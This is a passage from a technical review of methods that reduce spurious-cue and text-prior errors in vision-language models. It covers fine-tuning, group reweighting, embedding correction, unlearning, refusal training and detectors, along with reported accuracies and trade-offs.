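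Vo and colleagues also let o4-mini crop and zoom by running code. Its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, but it used the tools on just 29.7% of the questions. If the tools made no difference on the other questions, they raised accuracy by about six points where the model used them. The researchers had gained 21 points by removing the background themselves, so o4-mini might benefit more if it cropped more often and more accurately.

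Long reasoning also has a drawback. The model's answer depends partly on what it has already written, so an early misreading of the picture can act like a language prior. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models look at the picture again when they write something like "let me check the image again". They made 800 pairs of similar pictures, many of them mathematical diagrams, with a different answer to the same question for each picture. After a model had reasoned about the first picture, the researchers swapped in the second, added a sentence about checking the image, and let the model continue.

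| Qwen3-VL version | Second picture from the start | After the swap | After the swap, when the user asks for another look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The Thinking versions, trained to reason at length, lost the most, and they lost more when the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. A user request in a new message recovered much of the loss. Doubling the model's attention to the image raised the 8B Thinking version from 36.6% to 54.8%, so low attention to the image causes part of the failure.

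The experiment shows that a model's statement that it has checked the picture is poor evidence that it has. In ordinary use, pictures don't change halfway through an answer, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on its earlier description. The Thinking versions are also more accurate when the picture stays the same, so the experiment doesn't show that long reasoning lowers accuracy. A separate request to look again requires one more reply. Shi and colleagues tested this request on swapped pictures, so its value for correcting a misreading of an unchanged picture is less certain.

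### Fine-tuning on misleading pictures

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on SpuriVerse. They randomly split the 124 cues into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so no test cue appeared in training. They trained each model separately on the anchors, on the generated pictures with the cue, on ordinary questions, and on a mixture of the last two. The table gives averages over five random splits.

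| Training set | Llama-3.2-11B: anchors | Cue pictures | Ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: anchors | Cue pictures | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 39.2% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 51.4% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| Anchors | 59.2% | 60.5% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Cue pictures | 80.0% | 79.1% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
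| Cue pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Training on the cue pictures raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on unseen anchors from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Llama-3.2-11B gained 38 points on the anchors and lost 17 on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training set roughly halved the losses but also reduced the gains. In a further experiment, as Yang and colleagues increased the share of cue pictures in the training set from none to all, accuracy rose on the held-out cues and fell on ordinary questions.

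Each test split contains about 25 anchors, so one question changes the score by about four points. A score near 78% on a single split has a margin of about 16 points either way. Averaging over five splits reduces that margin, but by less if the splits share questions. A gain of 43 points is far too large to be chance, but Llama's nine-point difference between the cue pictures and the mixture could be due to chance.

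#### A general skill or a new shortcut?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractors and paying attention to the whole scene. The results on unseen cues and the transfer from generated pictures to the anchors, which come from existing benchmarks, support this. Training on a similar number of ordinary questions did not improve Qwen, so its improvement depends on something specific to the cue pictures. The case is weaker for Llama, which gained 12 points on the cue pictures from training on ordinary questions alone.

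But in every cue picture used for training, the option that the cue suggests is wrong. A model could learn to identify the suggested option and avoid it, which would work just as well for cues not used in training. It could also learn to choose B, the right answer to more than 60% of the questions. A preference for B alone can't explain Qwen's score of 78.4%, but it could account for much of the rise from 35.2%.

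Either habit would explain the drop on ordinary questions, where the tempting option is usually correct. But the drop doesn't prove that the models acquired one of these habits, because intensive training on a narrow set of generated pictures can also damage other abilities.

Pictures in which the cue is right would separate the two explanations. SpuriVerse's pairs can't do this, because the correct answer is the same with and without the cue. A researcher could instead take the held-out cues, shuffle the options, and add pictures such as a person with an umbrella in visible rain:

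| Picture | Correct answer | Model that reads the light | Model that avoids the tempting option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in sunshine | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Umbrella in rain | Rainy | Rainy | Sunny |

#### When the exchange pays

The computing cost is small, at about three hours on one data-centre graphics processor for each run on the cue pictures. The loss of accuracy matters more. Suppose that a share p of the questions in use resemble the anchors and the rest resemble the ordinary questions. Training Qwen on the cue pictures then improves its overall accuracy only if

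$$43.2\,p > 14.0\,(1-p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 24.5\%$$

For the mixed training set, the threshold is 18.5%. GPT-4o got only about 20% of the source questions wrong, counting errors of every kind, so the share on which a cue misleads a similar model is probably far below either threshold. The trade-off makes sense mainly where mistakes in unusual cases are much more serious than other mistakes.

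### Giving more weight to rare cases

Long before SpuriVerse, researchers tried to prevent shortcuts by changing how much each training picture counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which Waterbirds' 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Group-robust training, or Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

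θ stands for the model's weights, D_g is the set of training pictures in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one picture. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. A large network can fit every training picture, bringing every group's loss close to zero, so reweighting has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to memorise the exceptions.

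*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that Group DRO raised a CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 54.4% to 73.7%, while its average accuracy fell from 93.5% to 83.3%.

Group DRO needs a label for the cue in every training picture, so it can't handle a cue nobody has listed. A later method, Just Train Twice, doesn't need those labels. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Those pictures stand in for the rare groups, provided the first model hasn't memorised the pictures in those groups.

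Yang and colleagues point out that these methods generally assume fine-tuning for one task, which limits their use with general-purpose VLMs. The number of groups also grows exponentially with the number of cues. A yes/no question with ten cues, each present or absent, has 2,048 combinations of answer and cues, many of which would have no training pictures.

### Correcting the embeddings afterwards

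Other methods leave the trained encoder unchanged and correct its embeddings. Many start from a named cue, such as whether the background is a city or the countryside. They use captions to find the direction in the embedding space that corresponds to the cue, then remove that direction from every embedding.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, found that post-hoc debiasing can do more harm than good on UrbanCars. A simple linear classifier on uncorrected CLIP embeddings scored 38.7% in the worst group where both the background and the added object conflict with the car. After correction with PRISM, which uses a language model to suggest cues from the class names, it scored 3.2%. Giving PRISM the true cues raised this only to 17.7%, so naming the cues correctly isn't enough. An automated search such as *SPELUNKA*, which needs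 neither labelled groups nor manual inspection, might still find better cues than a language model suggests from class names.

The directions of the two cues in the embedding space have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or 81%, of the length of the other. A classifier can then switch to using what remains. Removing several directions can also delete information about the car itself.

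#### A correction that needs no named cue

Mertia and colleagues use the similarities between pictures instead. Two UrbanCars pictures of the same class of car on the same background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584, so CLIP's embeddings separate backgrounds about as strongly as they separate classes of car. The most similar pictures from different classes therefore tend to share a cue. Of the 986 different-class pairs above the chosen similarity threshold, 94.8% shared a background, an added object or both, compared with 18.1% of all different-class pairs.

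The method learns one matrix that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar pairs from the same class together. With s_ij as the cosine similarity of pictures i and j after applying the matrix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\big[s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}\big]_+ \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\big[m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}\big]_+$$

P contains the similar pairs from different classes, and Q contains the dissimilar pairs from the same class. The brackets replace negative values with zero, so a pair stops contributing once its similarity passes the margin m.

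On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 81.2%, and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%. On Waterbirds, which has one cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80.0%. The correction takes little compute to train because the matrix has about 0.6 million parameters, while the encoder has roughly 300 million.

Nobody has to list the cue, but the training set must contain exceptions to it. The method pushes apart pictures that share a cue but have different labels, such as a rainy picture and a sunny picture that both show an umbrella. If every umbrella in the training set appears in the rain, there is no sunny picture to pair with the rainy ones. The method also needs class labels and a new matrix for each task, and the researchers tuned its thresholds and margins separately for each dataset. It doesn't apply directly to a generative VLM, which has no fixed set of classes.

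### Unlearning links between objects and backgrounds

*Partition-Aware Unlearning* introduces a method for generative VLMs called PURGE, which trains a model to stop inferring an object from its surroundings. In the version with the best results on most tests, a language model suggests the cues, and the training uses two of the four combinations of object and cue. For boats and water, PURGE trains the model to keep answering "yes" when there is a boat without visible water, and to unlearn "yes" when there is water without a boat. The most successful loss is

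$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{yes})\big] + \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(\text{yes})}{P_{\theta_0}(\text{yes})}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The first term covers the boats without water, and the second covers the water without boats. P_θ is the probability the model assigns during training, P_θ₀ is the probability the original model assigns, and λ and β set the strength and sharpness of the unlearning. The second term's push weakens as the unlearning succeeds. With β = 1, once the probability of a false "yes" has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the push to lower it further is 18% as strong as at the start. Simply training the model to make the false answer less likely would keep the push at full strength, which can damage other abilities.

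In three tests on pictures without the object, the original model reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases, while the PURGE versions did so in 12% to 23%. On the four-way test of objects and cues, Qwen3.5-9B's overall accuracy rose from 59.8% to 77.2% and its worst-group accuracy from 47.5% to 59.2%.

PURGE appears to do little harm. On three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of the questions went from a right answer to a wrong one. But all three test spurious cues or hallucination, so this figure doesn't measure the effect on reading, arithmetic or general knowledge. It isn't comparable with the 14 points that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost on ordinary questions after training on SpuriVerse.

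Some of the reported improvements may also be overstated. Qwen3-VL-8B rises from 79.1% to 99.6% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a photograph, but Lan and colleagues measured between 94% and 98% for seven untreated open models on the same benchmark. The low starting score may come from how the researchers ran the test. The paper also gives two different scores for LLaVA-1.6-7B on MM-SpuBench after treatment, 71.9% in one comparison and 78.3% in another.

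The version that uses a language model's list of suggested cues will miss any cue that isn't on the list. Another version, PURGE-D, needs no list. It masks the object out of each photograph and trains the model not to answer "yes" to what is left, so the training covers the whole background. However, it needs an accurate outline of each object, and a model could learn to answer "no" whenever it detects the hole left by the mask, while still relying on the background in ordinary photographs. PURGE-D had the lowest rate of false reports, 12.3%, on pictures that showed only the background. On MM-SpuBench, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 73.8% to only 78.3%, while the version with the list reached 88.7%.

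### Declining to answer

The remaining methods deal with text shortcuts by having the system decline to answer when the image is missing or unrelated to the question. Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages partly to the lack of such cases in the usual training data, so their method, TIDE, adds them. Its first stage trains the connector to match each question more closely to its own image than to four wrong ones. The second stage trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired with four images: its own, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. The model is trained to answer normally when given the right image and to refuse when given any of the other three.

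The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image | What the rate measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers as if the image supported the question | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Answers as if the image supported the question | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Answers as if the image supported the question | 37.5% | 24.4% |
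| Right | Fails to answer a valid question | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Across ten base models, the combined mirage rate for the three kinds of invalid image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. A language model judged the replies, and a check against human labels suggests it overcounts mirages.

The improvement comes from including invalid images in training. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the same model only on questions with the right image, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, so ordinary fine-tuning can make the problem much worse. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the rate at 77.3%. Wrong images chosen at random worked about as well as carefully matched ones. The improvement also extends to unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten domains out of training and tested on it, the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after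 training on all ten.

The training also makes models refuse valid questions, and how often they do so is hard to predict. The four runs, which differed only in their random seed, failed to answer between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions. Average accuracy on valid images was 47.0% before training and 49.1% after, but in one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, it dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The refusals matter more when invalid images are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests have an invalid image, in the same mix as in the test. At Qwen's average rates, TIDE would prevent about 36 mirages and leave about 1,200 more valid questions unanswered.

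TIDE wouldn't help with the umbrella in sunshine. That photograph has the information needed to answer the question, so the model should answer, but nothing in the training makes it rely on the light. On HallusionBench, which includes images edited to contradict common knowledge, the model scored 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

#### A separate detector

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, leave the VLM unchanged and add a detector called TC-LIA. A separate, frozen CLIP model processes the image. At each of its layers, the detector compares the image patches with the question and averages the similarity of the ten closest patches. If the image is relevant, this similarity should rise in the later layers. The detector combines it with CLIP's final similarity score:

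$$\text{score} = 0.50\,s_{\text{final}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{late}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{late}}-s_{\text{early}}) + 0.10\,\text{slope}$$

The early and late terms are averages over the first and second halves of the layers, respectively, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the system refuses to answer.

TC-LIA sorted image-question pairs into related, unrelated and blank with 83.5% accuracy. It wrongly accepted 7.5% of all inputs, which is 10% of the invalid ones, since three quarters of the test inputs were invalid. Its other errors amount to 9.0% of all inputs. If nearly all of those are valid pairs that it rejected, as its near-perfect detection of blank images suggests, it refuses about 36% of valid questions. A fuller system that also asks the VLM whether the image is relevant reached 88.4% accuracy with the best of 14 VLMs, but by the same reasoning it still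 refuses about a fifth of valid questions. It adds about 6% to the response time.

CLIP's final similarity alone gives 82.1% accuracy, so the comparison across layers adds little. On chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, where a mix-up would be hardest to notice, the detector was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's. Miah and colleagues state that it can flag whether an image is relevant, but not whether an answer is correct, so a sunny photograph with an umbrella would pass whatever the VLM answered.

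Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with several detectors of this general kind on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One based on SigLIP matched TIDE's mirage rate of 6.0% and had slightly fewer unnecessary refusals (25.8% versus 29.2%). But the share of valid questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 38.4% with the detector and to 45.4% with TIDE. A detector can only discard answers, while fine-tuning can also change them. Unlike fine-tuning, though, a detector like TC-LIA works with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change.
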